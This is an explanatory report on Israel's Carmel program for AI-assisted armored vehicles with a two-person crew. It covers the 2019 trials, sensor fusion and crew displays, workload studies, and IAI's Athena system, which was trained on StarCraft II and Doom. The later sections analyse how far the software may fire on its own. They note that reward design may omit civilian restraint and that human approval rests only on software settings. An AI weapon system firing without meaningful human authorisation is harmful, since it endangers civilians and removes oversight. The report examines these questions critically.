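# Carmel, Israel's program for AI-assisted armored vehicles with a two-person crew

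## What Carmel set out to prove, and the 2019 trials

Carmel is a research program of Israel's Ministry of Defense. It aims to find out whether two soldiers can fight an armored vehicle that normally needs four, with every hatch shut, while sensors, displays and artificial intelligence (AI) take over much of the driving, searching and choice of weapons. The program is run by the ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development, known by its Hebrew acronym MAFAT. According to the ministry's October 2021 statement in Israel National News, its partners are the Ground Forces of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and MANTAK, the ministry's directorate for tanks and armored personnel carriers, which develops and produces the army's armored vehicles.

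Israel's Elbit Systems and two state-owned companies, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), competed in the first phase. Each built a demonstrator, a test vehicle built to show that a technology works, not to enter service. The ministry showed all three vehicles in August 2019, and in October 2021 it chose IAI to lead the next phase.

### Why the army wanted its hatches shut

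Israel's planners had urban combat in mind. Small enemy cells hide in built-up parts of Gaza and Lebanon, fire missiles from residential buildings, send explosive drones at advancing troops, and come out of tunnels to shoot, then disappear. The reporter Yaakov Lappin explained in JNS's *Israel seeks to change the face of the battlefield* that these cells form rings around the areas that hold rockets aimed at Israeli cities, and that ground forces have to break through the rings to stop the rocket fire.

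Anti-tank missiles make that dangerous. Brig. Gen. Baruch Matzliach, then head of MANTAK, said in a 2017 Israel Defense interview, *The Future Armored Vehicles of the IDF*, that enemy fire hit 800 Israeli tanks in the 1973 war and penetrated 500 of them. In Lebanon in 2006 it hit 47 and penetrated 21, still close to half. Since 2010 Israel has had Trophy, an active protection system that detects an incoming projectile by radar and blows it up a few dozen meters from the tank. Matzliach said active protection works against shaped-charge weapons such as anti-tank missiles, but not against armor-piercing shells from other tanks or explosives under or beside the road.

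Periscopes show only narrow slices of a tank's surroundings, which makes it hard to spot a missile team in a street with windows on both sides. Commanders therefore often ride with the hatch open and their heads exposed above the armor. Brig. Gen. Yaniv Rotem, MAFAT's head of research and development at the time of the trials, said in Israel Hayom's *Israel unveils prototypes for combat vehicle of the future* (2019) that crews in a closed vehicle "can advance without worrying about snipers or other things." To operate that way, they need another means of seeing what they would see from an open hatch.

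### Four jobs, two seats

A Merkava, Israel's main battle tank, has a crew of four. The commander searches for threats, picks targets, talks to the rest of the unit and directs the other three. The gunner aims and fires the main gun, the loader loads it, and the driver steers. French and Russian tanks have long used mechanical loaders, which reduce the crew to three. Going down to two is harder because the remaining jobs consist mostly of looking and deciding, and they all happen at once. The driver watches the ground ahead while the gunner looks through a magnified sight and the commander looks everywhere else. With only two people, one of them has to do two of these jobs at the same time, or a machine has to do one.

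Carmel's planners chose to automate the crew's work wherever possible. Brig. Gen. (res.) Didi Ben-Yoash, a former chief armor officer, presented a simulation of the vehicle at a conference in May 2017, which Israel Defense described in *Unveiled at Latrun Week*. Two soldiers would sit side by side. One would command, but either could perform every task on board. A "decision-support system" would navigate, drive, spot targets, aim and, where possible, fire, and the crew would do only what the system could not. Two years later, the ministry still described the crew's role in much the same way, writing that soldiers need only make decisions "that the mechanism cannot (yet) make by itself."

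Whether two people were enough to crew the vehicle depended largely on how much work automation left for them. At a conference in November 2022, a member of the ministry's Carmel team said Phase 1 focused on proving that it was feasible for two-person crews to operate armored vehicles under armor (Butterworth, 2022, *Future Armoured Vehicles Survivability 2022*). This is a modest claim, because it does not require two soldiers to do the work as well as four.

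Reporters at the 2019 showing asked why the ministry wanted anybody on board. Rotem answered that the person in the vehicle makes the decision, and that "you need someone who thinks more than a machine." A second defense official told Israel Hayom that the prototypes could in theory run by remote control, but that jamming or signal delays might make them less effective in battle.

### When the program began

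The idea of a two-soldier tank predates Carmel. The Jerusalem Post's *The IDF's future tank*, which Army Recognition (2012) dated to July 2012, reported that a team of combat and technical officers began planning a successor to the Merkava in 2011. The proposals at the time of the report included a two-man crew, a hybrid engine and a laser or electromagnetic pulse cannon, and the army hoped to have the tank by 2020. By February 2015 the plans had become less ambitious. *After the Merkava* (Inbar, 2015) described a team still debating basics, such as whether a future tank should be lighter than the 70-ton Merkava, while the defense establishment had not decided to develop one.

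According to GlobalSecurity.org's *Carmel Future Fighting Vehicle*, a compilation that names few of its sources, two teams were working in parallel by 2015. Ben-Yoash's team in the ministry had a tracked design called Carmel, and MANTAK had a wheeled one. The wheeled design is consistent with the Eitan, the eight-wheeled personnel carrier that Israel unveiled on 1 August 2016.

Sources disagree about when the program proper began. In a release dated 4 August 2019 and reproduced in diplomacy.co.il's *The Carmel Program* (2019), the ministry put the launch three years earlier, which would be 2016. Shephard Media's *Israel bets on AI with Carmel* and The Defense Post's *IAI to Lead Development of Israel's Future Carmel Tank* both give 2016 explicitly. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Accelerated development of autonomous ground vehicles is revolutionizing Israel's military* (2021) instead gives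 2019.

The 2019 launch date cannot be right, because all three companies were already installing systems for the two-soldier crew when Ben-Yoash spoke in May 2017. The TRENDS paper probably mistook the public showing for the launch. CTech's *Israel Unveils New Armored Vehicle* (2017) reported in September that Carmel was in the "early stages of a three-year development plan". That could suggest a start later than 2016, but it may refer to the companies' work and not to the ministry's decision. The best start date for the program is 2016, after several years of studies.

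### The trials of summer 2019

The companies had no new vehicle to test, so the IDF lent them old M113s, as Globes' *Israeli defense cos unveil armored fighting vehicle technologies* reported, and each company fitted one with its own sensors, computers and crew station. The M113 is an American personnel carrier from the 1960s, which Breaking Defense's *Israel Unveils New Ground Forces Concept* (2019) called "basically an armored box on tracks." A vehicle this basic was enough for the trials, and because all three companies used the same model, differences between them would come mostly from the equipment inside.

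Breaking Defense also reported Rotem as saying that the three proposals were being field-tested on the Merkava, the Eitan and the Namer, a heavy tracked carrier. This looks like a misunderstanding. The same article reports that the suites were on M113s, as do Globes, Defense Update and the Washington Post reporters Smith and Dayan (2020), in *A new Israeli tank features Xbox controllers*. In CBN News' *Israel unveils combat vehicle technology of the future*, Rotem said the same three vehicles would receive the technology later.

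Testing lasted about a month, and each company had one week. Seth Frantzman, who visited the site at Elyakim in northern Israel for Defense News, gave the fullest description in Middle East Forum's *Israel's Carmel Program*. Every vehicle went through four scenarios, with both day and night operation, and a mock village at the base represented an urban area controlled by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The IDF had given the companies five problems to solve, and Frantzman named three: finding targets that are hard for sensors to detect, an AI-based support system, and autonomous driving. According to the ministry's release in Israel Defense's *IMOD, IDF Reveal Carmel AFV Demonstrators*, the Ground Forces defined the scenarios, and a team of MAFAT experts judged the results against criteria fixed in advance.

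The three entries differed mainly in how the crew saw outside the vehicle. Elbit used a helmet display, Rafael used large screens that imitate a transparent cockpit, and IAI used a panoramic screen with a video-game controller.

On 4 August 2019 the ministry presented the three demonstrators to its director general, the deputy chief of the general staff, the commander of the Ground Forces and a delegation from the US Army. Rotem told journalists that "all the industries were successful" and that the tests had shown "that only two soldiers can operate armored vehicles and conduct mission." The general told CBN News that the capabilities were "doable."

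The ministry's release gives neither the criteria nor any scores, and it does not rank the companies. The press reports from the day do not supply this information either. AFP's *Israel unveils prototype 'tanks of the future'* (2019) attributes the verdict to the ministry, describing tests "that the ministry says were successful." MAFAT ran the program, judged the trials and announced the result, on a day when it was also showing the technology to a possible foreign customer. The verdict may still be correct, but a test that every company passes is informative only if the standard was high, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was.

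The public accounts don't compare the two-person crews with an ordinary four-person crew in the same scenarios, so they don't show what the smaller crew gave up, if anything. They also leave out how many targets the crews found or missed, how often they had to take over from the automation, and who the crew members were. Brig. Gen. Guy Hasson, the chief armor officer, spoke of "very young people" operating the vehicles with good intuition, who could have been conscripts or company staff.

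A week of scenarios also covers only a small part of a tank crew's work. Crews refuel, load ammunition, repair broken tracks and stand guard at night. None of the accounts mentions these tasks, which a crew of two would have to do with half as many people as a crew of four.

William F. Owen, a defense analyst and British veteran, gave Smith and Dayan a fairly balanced assessment. He considered some of the technology clever and sturdy but said it would still be "a big leap."

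### The vehicle on paper

The M113s stood in for a vehicle that had not been built. Defense Update described it in 2019 as a 35-ton light combat vehicle with a medium-caliber automatic cannon and missiles. A diesel generator would charge batteries that would power both the drive and the electronics. The planned weight had changed little over the years. The Algemeiner's *Israel Defense Industries Unveil Prototypes for New Generation Armored Vehicles*, from around the time of the Eitan's unveiling, put it at about 32 tons, half that of a Merkava Mk 4.

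Two people need less space than four, so a smaller crew leaves less volume to armor and allows a smaller, lighter vehicle that can get through dense streets more easily. The vehicle also has thinner protection, and the design relied on active protection to compensate. That reliance is in tension with Matzliach's interview, in which the head of MANTAK warned against relying on active protection alone because it does not address some of the dangers to a tank.

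The 2019 trials tested the minimum crew needed to run one vehicle, two people, but the planners already expected some vehicles to carry more. Ben-Yoash's cockpit had room for a third soldier, who would operate drones, ground robots or long-range munitions. In a unit commander's vehicle, the platoon or company commander would take the third seat. Matzliach likewise spoke of "two or three" crew members.

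MAFAT was developing other parts of the vehicle separately and did not show them in August 2019. The ministry listed hybrid propulsion, cyber defense, active camouflage, a system for identifying friendly troops and a multi-task radar. Defense Update added high-energy lasers to the list, and Globes added new armor. Defense Update also reported that the radar would serve the active protection system and track drones, vehicles and people. The trials therefore provide some evidence about the crew station and the software, but very little about whether a 35-ton hybrid vehicle would survive in a city.

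The ministry's position was that the program "does not produce a new vehicle." According to AFP, Carmel aimed to develop "not the vehicle itself, but its brains and sensors", for installation in existing tanks. Matzliach had told Israel Defense in 2017 that the ministry saw no need for a new tank at that point, and unnamed sources in the Algemeiner's report had denied that Carmel was a replacement for the Merkava Mk 4. However, CTech wrote in 2017 that Carmel would replace the Merkava, as did Etsion in *Israel's Defense Ministry Demonstrates New Autonomous Armored Vehicles*, after the 2019 showing.

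The confusion is understandable, because the earlier planning team had been looking for a Merkava successor and the name, according to GlobalSecurity.org, is a Hebrew acronym for "Advanced Ground Combat Vehicle." Lappin, in *Israel's Carmel future AFV programme unveined*, reported that the ministry would first install the new capabilities gradually in the Merkava, Namer and Eitan, and would begin developing a vehicle around them at some unspecified later time. In August 2019 there was no decision to build one, and Rotem said it was too soon to give a timeframe or a budget.

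## How two soldiers see and operate the vehicle with the hatches closed

With the hatches shut, the crew depends on sensors for nearly everything it would otherwise see and hear. Before Carmel began, Minkov, Brickner and colleagues tested a two-person closed vehicle in the Israeli army's simulators. In *Future Combat Vehicle (FCV)* (2013), they called the open hatch "still the best solution" for sharpness and field of view. Carmel's designers therefore had to make up for the lost sharpness and field of view before they could offer the crew anything extra.

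### From the sensors to the crew

Defense Update listed the inputs as video cameras, thermal imagers, radars, acoustic sensors, lasers and drones. Cameras supply the color and detail a soldier needs to tell whether a man on a balcony is armed, but they need light and a clean lens. Elbit's demonstrator had more than forty cameras, according to Middle East Forum. Raanan Horowitz, the company's American chief executive, told Army Times (2018) that when Elbit first fitted its helmet display to an American Stryker carrier, it used only three sensors already on the vehicle, and that the US Army wanted six.

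Even with good coverage, crews in the Israeli simulator couldn't see the ground right beside the vehicle because its own structure hid it. They also misjudged distances and hit obstacles, especially in towns, and misread slopes badly enough to roll the vehicle over.

Thermal imagers detect heat, so they work at night and can pick out a person against a cooler wall. Ordinary window glass blocks most of that heat, which is a serious limit in a city, and some military smokes block it too. Radar works through dust and darkness and measures distance, but buildings can block it or create confusing echoes. IAI's demonstrator had one radar for finding targets and another for active protection, according to Globes' *IAI ELTA unveils CARMEL ground combat vehicle*. JNS reported that crews would also be able to see fighters hiding inside buildings, but didn't name the sensor that would do this. Some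 radars can detect movement behind some walls, so this is possible, but nothing published from the trials demonstrates it.

Other sensors react to an attack. Elbit installed an acoustic system called MAY, and IAI had a detector for hostile fire. Acoustic sensors can give the direction of a shot, though echoes between buildings can cause errors. A laser warning receiver alerts the crew when someone uses a laser to measure the range to their vehicle or guide a weapon. It gives no warning when a fighter aims a rocket-propelled grenade by eye.

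A drone can look behind the next building, which no sensor on the hull can do. Rafael used its three-kilogram Firefly, which can also attack. Valpolini (2019), in *First-ever “live” test drive of Rafael’s Transparent Cockpit Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, gave its flight time as 15 minutes with a warhead, or 30 minutes with a second battery instead. Jamming can cut the drone's link to the vehicle. The public accounts of the 2019 trials don't cover how any of this equipment coped with jamming, smoke, dust or mud.

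Two people could not watch all these feeds separately, so sensor fusion combines them into one picture. Each sensor supplies a direction and perhaps a distance or a type of object. The computer uses the vehicle's position and heading to convert these readings to common coordinates, then works out which ones belong to the same thing. If an acoustic sensor picks up a shot from the left, a radar has tracked movement there, and a thermal camera turns and finds a person, the crew should see one symbol over one window instead of three readings to compare.

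A wrong match would put the symbol over the wrong window, and soldiers with no direct view have few ways to notice the error. A correct symbol can also be confusing. Minkov and colleagues observed crews who saw an object on their map but had trouble finding it in the view outside.

### Three ways to show the picture

Elbit used its IronVision helmet display, which the ministry had already picked for the Merkava Mk 4 Barak. The display takes video from the outside cameras and shows the view in whatever direction the wearer is facing, so a soldier who turns left sees the street instead of the armor. A button switches the image to a weapon sight or a drone's camera, and the visor folds away like night-vision goggles, according to Elbit's brochure, *IronVision* (2022).

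To mark a target, the wearer looks at it and designates it through the helmet, and the weapon turns to the same line of sight. Mönch's *IRON VISION Contributing to CARMEL Future Combat Vehicle Project* reports that the crew can also drive by line of sight. The demonstrator also had a joystick, and its two sets of equipment were identical, so the soldiers could choose who did which job. One could look out from the hull while the other had the all-round view from the turret.

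Helmet displays make some people sick. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2017) reported that some users have this problem at first and others have it every time. The brochure claims Elbit's distortion correction prevents motion sickness, but it gives no test results. Flat screens don't avoid the problem entirely. Minkov and colleagues warned that cameras fixed to a moving vehicle shake along with the people watching their video, which can create false impressions of motion. Their simulator didn't move, so they couldn't test this.

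Rafael's "transparent cockpit" shows the outside view on large screens. The upper part normally shows the forward 180 degrees and the lower part the rear 180 degrees, but the crew can swap them if a threat appears behind. Augmented reality graphics drawn over the live picture show friendly forces, targets and routes. A soldier marks a possible target by touching it on the screen, and the other vehicles in the formation receive the mark at once. Software then identifies the target type and proposes a weapon. Valpolini described firing within a few seconds of the touch. The commander normally ran the mission while the operator handled the attack and watched for threats.

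In Rafael's demonstration, a red sign on the screen warned of a roadside bomb and the system began planning another route. Intelligence had already obtained images of the man who planted the bomb, and the vehicle's own sensors did not find it. The demonstration showed that the vehicle could use a warning from elsewhere, which is useful, but not that it could detect a bomb itself.

IAI gave both soldiers one panoramic screen. A map, the remaining ammunition and a list of weapons appear around the edges of the view, as in a shooting game. The soldiers use smaller touchscreens to set the vehicle's speed and change weapons, and an Xbox controller to steer and operate the weapon systems. The software detects and classifies targets itself, but firing still requires human action. Published descriptions don't explain which buttons move the view or the gun, or how a soldier would mark a target that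 the software missed.

| | Elbit | Rafael | IAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main display | Helmet visor | Large screens with augmented reality | Shared panoramic screen |
| Looking around | Turn the head | Front view above, rear view below; swap if needed | Look across the screen |
| Marking a target | Look at it and designate it | Touch it | Software detects and classifies it |
| Directing a weapon | Weapon follows the helmet's line of sight | Software proposes a weapon after the touch | Choose on a touchscreen, control with the Xbox controller |

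### Why IAI chose a game controller

IAI's station originally had a joystick like a fighter jet's. The company let teenagers, people about to enter the army and people who had finished their service play with a simulation of the vehicle, and the gamers criticized the stick. Meir Shabtai, who ran IAI's robotics operations, told Smith and Dayan that "they wanted something lighter and more portable" that they could hold in their laps. Israeli crews are mostly 18 to 21 years old, and many already know a game controller's buttons. The US Navy had similarly chosen a game controller for the periscope of the submarine USS *Colorado*, which entered service in 2018.

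The gamer sessions are decent evidence of what young users prefer, but IAI has not published scores comparing the two controls. A controller that is comfortable in a quiet room may be harder to use accurately in a vehicle crossing rough ground. Moshe Friedman, one of the project's programmers, said users would still have to learn how to operate a tank or personnel carrier.

Shabtai's team also rejected virtual-reality goggles because it didn't want war to feel like a game and wanted the two soldiers to share a view of what was happening. "When you're dealing with the battle arena itself, you can't be alone," Shabtai said. The Israeli simulator experiments give some support to sharing a view. The simulator's two seats had overlapping forward screens, and Minkov and colleagues found that handling objects by touch made crew communication very effective, though they wanted to repeat the test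 in a vibrating vehicle. A helmet lets each soldier search in a different direction without taking over a shared screen, but nobody has published a direct comparison of helmets and shared screens.

### Are two people enough?

The worry about small crews is old. French tank crews in 1940 were overburdened, while most German tanks divided the same work among a commander, a gunner and a loader. Breaking Defense (2020) credits that division with helping the Germans outfight the French. Better sensors can add to the burden. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2010) noted that all four crew members of an American M1 tank had a thermal sight by 2010, and that they also had a rear camera and a machine-gun sight to watch. The US Army was then debating whether to cut the crew to three.

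The most relevant test, by Minkov and colleagues, compared two-person crews with a four-person tank. A commander and a "warrior" sat side by side in a simulator, each with five large screens. The same teams also fought from a simulator of an existing tank. The test had 16 scenarios in towns, villages and open country. When each vehicle fought alone, the results were similar. Both kinds of crew had trouble keeping track when more than two things happened at once.

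This is encouraging for Carmel but weak evidence of equality. Only two crews took part in each of the two experiments, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The army also removed the detailed figures for security reasons. The paper counts two participants per crew but doesn't explain who filled the other two seats in the four-person tank.

In the second experiment the commander also had to lead another tank. New aids, including a view from above and a slope warning, had ended the collisions and rollovers. But leading the platoon and running the vehicle interfered with each other. Crews destroyed 27 percent of targets when the commander worked from the two-person vehicle and 43 percent from the four-person tank. Minkov and colleagues concluded that commanders needed either more automation or a third crew member. Carmel's planners pursued automation but also left room for a third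 person, and the Phase 2 vehicle has four operator stations, as Butterworth reported in *IMOD outlines plans for Phase 2 of Carmel programme* (2022).

IAI tries to keep the workload manageable for two soldiers by automating the jobs that crews used to do. It says the crew can "define, supervise and interfere only when there is a necessity or need." Yoav Turgeman, head of its Elta subsidiary, said in Israel Hayom's *IDF's AI-powered ground vehicles set to transform urban combat* (2021) that the operator could manage the battle without worrying about hitting a wall or finding the vehicle's place on a map. This approach is good if the automation is reliable, because it removes the driving and much of the searching that overload a small crew. But if the automation needs frequent correction, the soldiers have to supervise it and do the work as well.

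American research suggests the same. *Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (Anderson, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) describes an Army model in which a person doing two sets of tasks without technical aids quickly became overloaded. The Army then put two-soldier crews in modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the Army's armor modernization, told Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* that the crews could maneuver, watch for threats and engage targets without being overwhelmed. An unnamed industry source disagreed, saying decisions would overwhelm two people "no matter how much AI is added." William F. Owen took a position somewhere between the two, considering Carmel's technology clever but "a big leap."

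The U.S. Army has kept the idea of a two-person crew for the XM30, the Bradley's planned replacement. Soldiers were due to receive prototypes in fall 2026 and test them until March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle*. Those tests should provide better evidence on crew workload, but less on how two people would handle a tank's chores, because the XM30 also carries six infantry soldiers who could help.

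Armor officers' strongest objections concern chores such as guard duty and repairs. In *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3* (2018), Col. Rich Creed, a career US armor officer, argued only against cutting the crew from four to three, but his points apply with more force to a crew of two. Crews have to guard their position while they repair the vehicle, eat and sleep, and replacing a track is miserable work even for four people. Somebody often has to get out to guide the driver through a tight space or talk to infantry.

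*Crew Performance Requirements for Emerging Armor Weapons Systems* (Campbell, Taylor and Campbell, 1982), a study for the US Army, reports that four-man crews finished a set of maintenance checks in an average of 22 minutes, while three-man and two-man crews both averaged 38. With only three crews of each size, the tie between two and three may be chance. The researchers also asked 40 experienced tank soldiers whether a crew could keep a light tank running and secure for eight hours with one man away on guard. Thirty-seven thought a crew of three could do it, and 11 thought a crew of two could. Most had never seen the vehicle. Of 13 men who had crewed it, 12 thought three could do it and one thought two could.

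Many respondents also distrusted new technology, and one wrote that a smaller crew "will not work because people don't expect it to work." Some of their doubts may have been prejudice, but guard duty is a real problem for a crew of two, because when one soldier sleeps, the other has to keep watch alone. Carmel's sensors could help with that watch, and a support unit could take over repairs, though this would move some of the work to other soldiers instead of eliminating it.

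Losing a crew member is harder still, because a Carmel crew would be left with one soldier, who might also have to treat the casualty, while a four-person crew would still have three. Automation helps because either soldier can do every job from either seat, and Elta demonstrated its vehicle running autonomously with a single soldier monitoring it. The remaining soldier might be able to drive away if the hit had not also disabled the cameras or the computer.

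## What the AI does and what the crew decides

Athena is the onboard computer system in IAI's version of Carmel. It drives the vehicle, ranks threats and recommends responses. Elbit and Rafael also automated much of the crew's work, and Israel Defense credited Rafael's software with planning missions, driving and operating all the weapons at once. But IAI has described its system in the most detail, so Athena is the best case for working out what the machine does and what it leaves to the two soldiers. Most of that detail comes from IAI, which had reasons to describe Athena favorably. The company was also looking for an American partner to enter a similar US Army competition, according to Janes' *Israel selects IAI to develop Carmel AFV concept* (2021).

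### What Athena controls and what it recommends

Athena takes in data from the vehicle's radars, cameras and hostile-fire detector, along with intelligence from outside the vehicle. *IAI Selected For Carmel Future AFV Technologies* (2021), IAI's October 2021 press release as published by Joint Forces News, also lists signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other electronic emissions, among the inputs. TRENDS Research & Advisory reported that Nissim Sasson, an engineering director at IAI's Elta subsidiary, wanted Athena to detect an enemy three kilometers away, a missile fired at the vehicle and an approaching drone.

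The system also controls the engine, steering, sensors and weapons, so it can carry out its own recommendations. Globes reported that at IAI's 2019 demonstration it managed a remote-controlled weapon station, an attack drone, interceptors against incoming missiles and electronic countermeasures. IAI designed Athena and the driving system as kits for other vehicles.

Athena takes over driving more completely than any other job. In JNS's *Israel’s Carmel future combat vehicle concept uses artificial intelligence to locate enemy*, Elta's Turgeman said the vehicle can drive itself off-road and recalculate its route around obstacles. Smith and Dayan listed fully autonomous, semiautonomous and manual modes.

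IAI's public descriptions don't explain how Athena calculates a route. Planners of this type commonly divide the ground into small cells, give each one a penalty for slope, obstacles and exposure to the enemy, and search for the path with the lowest total. When the sensors find a missile team, the penalty rises for every street the team can see, and the best path shifts to other streets. This would fit the account in Defense Update, in which the vehicle responds to "the planned route, terrain, and threat."

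Athena also ranks the threats it has detected, advises the crew to advance or take cover, and matches a weapon to each target. IAI's Shabtai told Smith and Dayan that if a single enemy fires a rifle from a populated area, for example, the system does not offer the operator a missile.

The restriction in Shabtai's example is sensible and could save civilians. But the software rules out a weapon before the soldiers see their choices, so the people who wrote its rules have already made part of the decision. The restriction also works only if Athena identifies the target correctly. If it mistook a lone rifleman for a missile team, the missile might appear on the list.

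### One engagement, from the shot to the approval

The following engagement is an illustration assembled from the published descriptions. It did not take place in the trials.

Carmel's active protection system has to launch its interceptors automatically, because a rocket fired from 200 meters away arrives in about a second, which leaves the crew no time to approve anything. The ministry's October 2021 statement, as quoted by JNS, included "defense" among Carmel's autonomous capabilities, along with travel, detecting threats and acquiring targets, but did not include firing at people.

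Meanwhile, the hostile-fire detector has picked up the launch, and sensor fusion marks one window as the source. The mark could be wrong. At 200 meters, a one-degree error moves it about 3.5 meters sideways, enough to put it on the neighbors' window.

The thermal camera then finds a person near the mark, and the software has to classify that person, who may be the shooter, a resident who came to look, or an Israeli soldier already inside the building. Tracking of friendly forces, which IAI says it demonstrated, would help identify the soldier if his reported position is up to date, but it would not help identify the resident. If the shooter has already left the room, a mark on the correct window would still lead the crew to the wrong person.

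Athena ranks the shooter above the other threats and recommends that the vehicle back up behind the corner building and return fire with its machine gun. One of the soldiers looks at the marked window on the screen and has to approve or reject the shot.

A careful soldier would check for a weapon, look for other people in the room, and consider whether the shot is still necessary once the vehicle has cover. These checks could take several seconds, and another rocket may be on the way. If Athena has been right all morning, the soldier would be tempted to approve the shot before checking. The soldier also relies on the same cameras as Athena, so smoke or glare that misled the software could easily mislead the soldier too.

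Taking longer is also risky, because the shooter may escape or fire again. A rule that forced crews to wait would protect some residents but endanger some soldiers.

How the system presents its advice could also affect the crew's decisions. In April 2021 IAI showed the Daily Telegraph a simulated battle in which Athena marked enemy fighters inside buildings and underground. The commander then received a menu of the best ways to attack them, according to a summary of the Telegraph story by the Armenian outlet NEWS.am. Such a menu helps a commander choose how to attack, but a commander in a hurry may not consider whether to attack at all.

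### Training in StarCraft II and Doom

Smith and Dayan reported in July 2020 that IAI trained the AI mostly on *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which players command armies from above. The team also used a few other games, including the first-person shooter *Doom*, and thousands of scenarios it generated with its own technology. Moshe Beutel, who led the algorithm group, said the games taught the AI strategies for navigation, target detection and weapon selection.

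The method was reinforcement learning. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* explains that a computer system learns skills this way by interacting with its surroundings and getting virtual rewards when it does something right. A program that knows nothing about the game starts by trying moves more or less at random. When a series of moves earns a reward, the program becomes more likely to repeat them in similar situations. Over many thousands of attempts, this can add up to a strategy.

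What the AI learns depends on what it is rewarded for. In a Chinese experiment described by *Science News*, each member of an AI team playing *StarCraft* earned rewards when enemies were eliminated nearby and when the whole team won. Those rewards train software to kill enemies and win, but not to avoid hitting anyone else. IAI has not said what it rewarded. A normal *StarCraft II* match has no civilians whom players must spare, so if IAI wanted its AI to show restraint, it would have had to teach that in the added scenarios or program it as a rule.

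Games are still a reasonable place to start. A program can play through more battles in a week than a tank crew could fight in a career, with no risk of injury. *StarCraft* players, like soldiers in urban combat, face constantly changing situations with incomplete information. Google's DeepMind, whose AI had beaten a professional player the year before, recommended the game for AI research for those reasons.

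IAI reported a narrow result. Beutel said that after two weeks the bots, the programs that played the games, were 20 to 30 percent better than humans at getting from one point to another while fighting several enemies. "Better" meant "getting to the end point without getting hurt."

It isn't clear what the percentage refers to. If it counts successful runs, and the humans got through unhurt in 60 out of 100, then 20 percent better could mean 72 runs, or 80 if Beutel meant percentage points. On this reading, the humans must have failed fairly often, because a 20 percent improvement on 90 successful runs out of 100 would have been impossible. Smith and Dayan's article doesn't give the number of players or runs, or say whether the humans were tank soldiers, good gamers or beginners.

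The measure also leaves out most of what an army would want to know. A bot could score well by taking a long detour or by shooting everything that moved. Hitting the wrong target would lower its score only if the bot took damage as a result.

A real vehicle also has problems that a game can leave out. It has to find an enemy before it can avoid him, even when mud covers its cameras and concrete walls reflect its radar. Its tracks slip, and its opponents change their methods after each battle. The game result is decent evidence that the software could learn to plan a route under fire, but very weak evidence of how a Carmel would perform in Gaza or Lebanon. The result is also early, and the software may have improved a great deal since.

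Later reports describe more capable IAI systems but don't give the missing numbers. The 2021 press release describes a system that classifies targets in real time and tells friend from foe "quickly and accurately," but it gives no figures for speed or accuracy. Defense Update describes a newer mission-management system, Automission, that uses machine learning techniques that "constantly evolve through operational deployment." If this means the software keeps learning in the field, a test before delivery would not show how it behaves a year later, and the army would have to keep testing it.

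The best later evidence comes from the war in Gaza. Lappin reports in *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* that Amir Geva, IAI's executive vice-president for North America, said in October 2024 that the company's technology had enabled the army to carry out "fully robotic combat missions." Geva's examples were clearing paths, bridging and dealing with improvised bombs. If the vehicles planned and drove these missions themselves, this is better evidence for the driving than any game, though none of these jobs requires software to tell a fighter from a resident.

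### Who decides to fire

According to Smith and Dayan, IAI's vehicle needs "a human action" before it fires. Turgeman similarly told JNS in November 2021 that Athena presents "all significant decision recommendations" to a human operator for approval. TRENDS Research & Advisory used stricter wording that month, writing that operators must approve or reject the recommendations.

In other accounts, the machine has more freedom. The Jerusalem Post's 2019 interview with Shabtai describes a vehicle that can itself decide to fire. Industry sources at the August 2019 showing told JNS that the prototypes could automatically return fire at anyone who shot at them, if programmed to do so. According to NEWS.am's summary of the Telegraph demonstration, Athena could attack automatically if connected to the tank's fire controls, but the commander makes the final decision.

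These accounts are probably compatible. Those that give the machine more freedom describe what the equipment can do, while the others describe how IAI intended crews to use it. IAI may also have changed its design or public position between 2019 and 2020, since Shabtai was a source for both the Jerusalem Post and the Washington Post. Either way, nothing in the hardware seems to prevent the vehicle from firing by itself. The requirement for a human comes from software settings and army orders, so the army could change it without building a new vehicle.

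The phrase "a human action" is also vague, since it covers both pulling a trigger for every shot and switching on a mode in which the vehicle returns fire for the next ten minutes. Turgeman's "significant" is similarly vague, because somebody has to decide which recommendations are significant.

There is a real case for automatic return fire, because it is faster than any soldier and a busy crew of two may miss the shooter altogether. Someone who has just fired a rocket is also a clearer target than someone the software has only flagged as suspicious. But the vehicle would be firing at the estimated source of the shot, and the illustration above shows several ways that estimate could be wrong. An enemy who knew about the setting could also exploit it by shooting from beside a crowded shelter and leaving before the vehicle fired back.

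MAFAT's Rotem told JNS in 2019 that "AI can find the target, but a human sees the overall environment." In RUSI's *Israel developing AI 'super-brain' to run automated attacks in battlefield* (2021), Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the London think tank, said automated attack was realistic and available but "not necessarily deployable," partly because armies were unsure of the consequences of using it.

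IAI has since stated its position more firmly, but its examples still leave the human's role in firing unclear. In *Unlocking the Maneuver*, an article on the company's website, reserve colonel Amnon Ben-Yair insists that only human commanders may authorize lethal force. He also describes an imagined convoy under fire whose unmanned vehicles "autonomously advance to suppress the threat." Suppressing an enemy normally means shooting at him, but the scenario doesn't mention a commander approving it. There is a similar ambiguity in IAI's Ariel system for directing robots. Operators can authorize engagements, but the system can also respond to threats automatically, according to Army Recognition's *Israel’s new Ariel ELA-6992 Robotic Combat Task Force closes sensor-to-shooter loop*. An automatic response could mean issuing an alert, jamming or firing.

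The most recent official statement favors the crew. On 2 December 2026, Brig. Gen. Shai Amiel, the head of MANTAK, said of the upgraded Eitan that "the human inside the vehicle will prevail, and the robots will assist him" (The Jerusalem Post, *Defense Ministry reveals initiative to completely redesign tank*). His remark makes the intent clear but doesn't specify who has to approve a shot.

### Israel's rules and the missing error rate

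Israel's public position on autonomous weapons would allow a good deal of automation. Asaf Segev of the Foreign Ministry told a United Nations meeting that human judgment would apply throughout a weapon's life, from development and testing to planning and deployment. The statement, *Human Element in the use of lethal force* (Segev, 2019), makes the person who decides to use the weapon responsible for using it lawfully and, if necessary, for restricting it to a certain area or a limited time. A commander who switched on automatic return fire for one street and one hour could arguably meet this standard without approving any individual shot.

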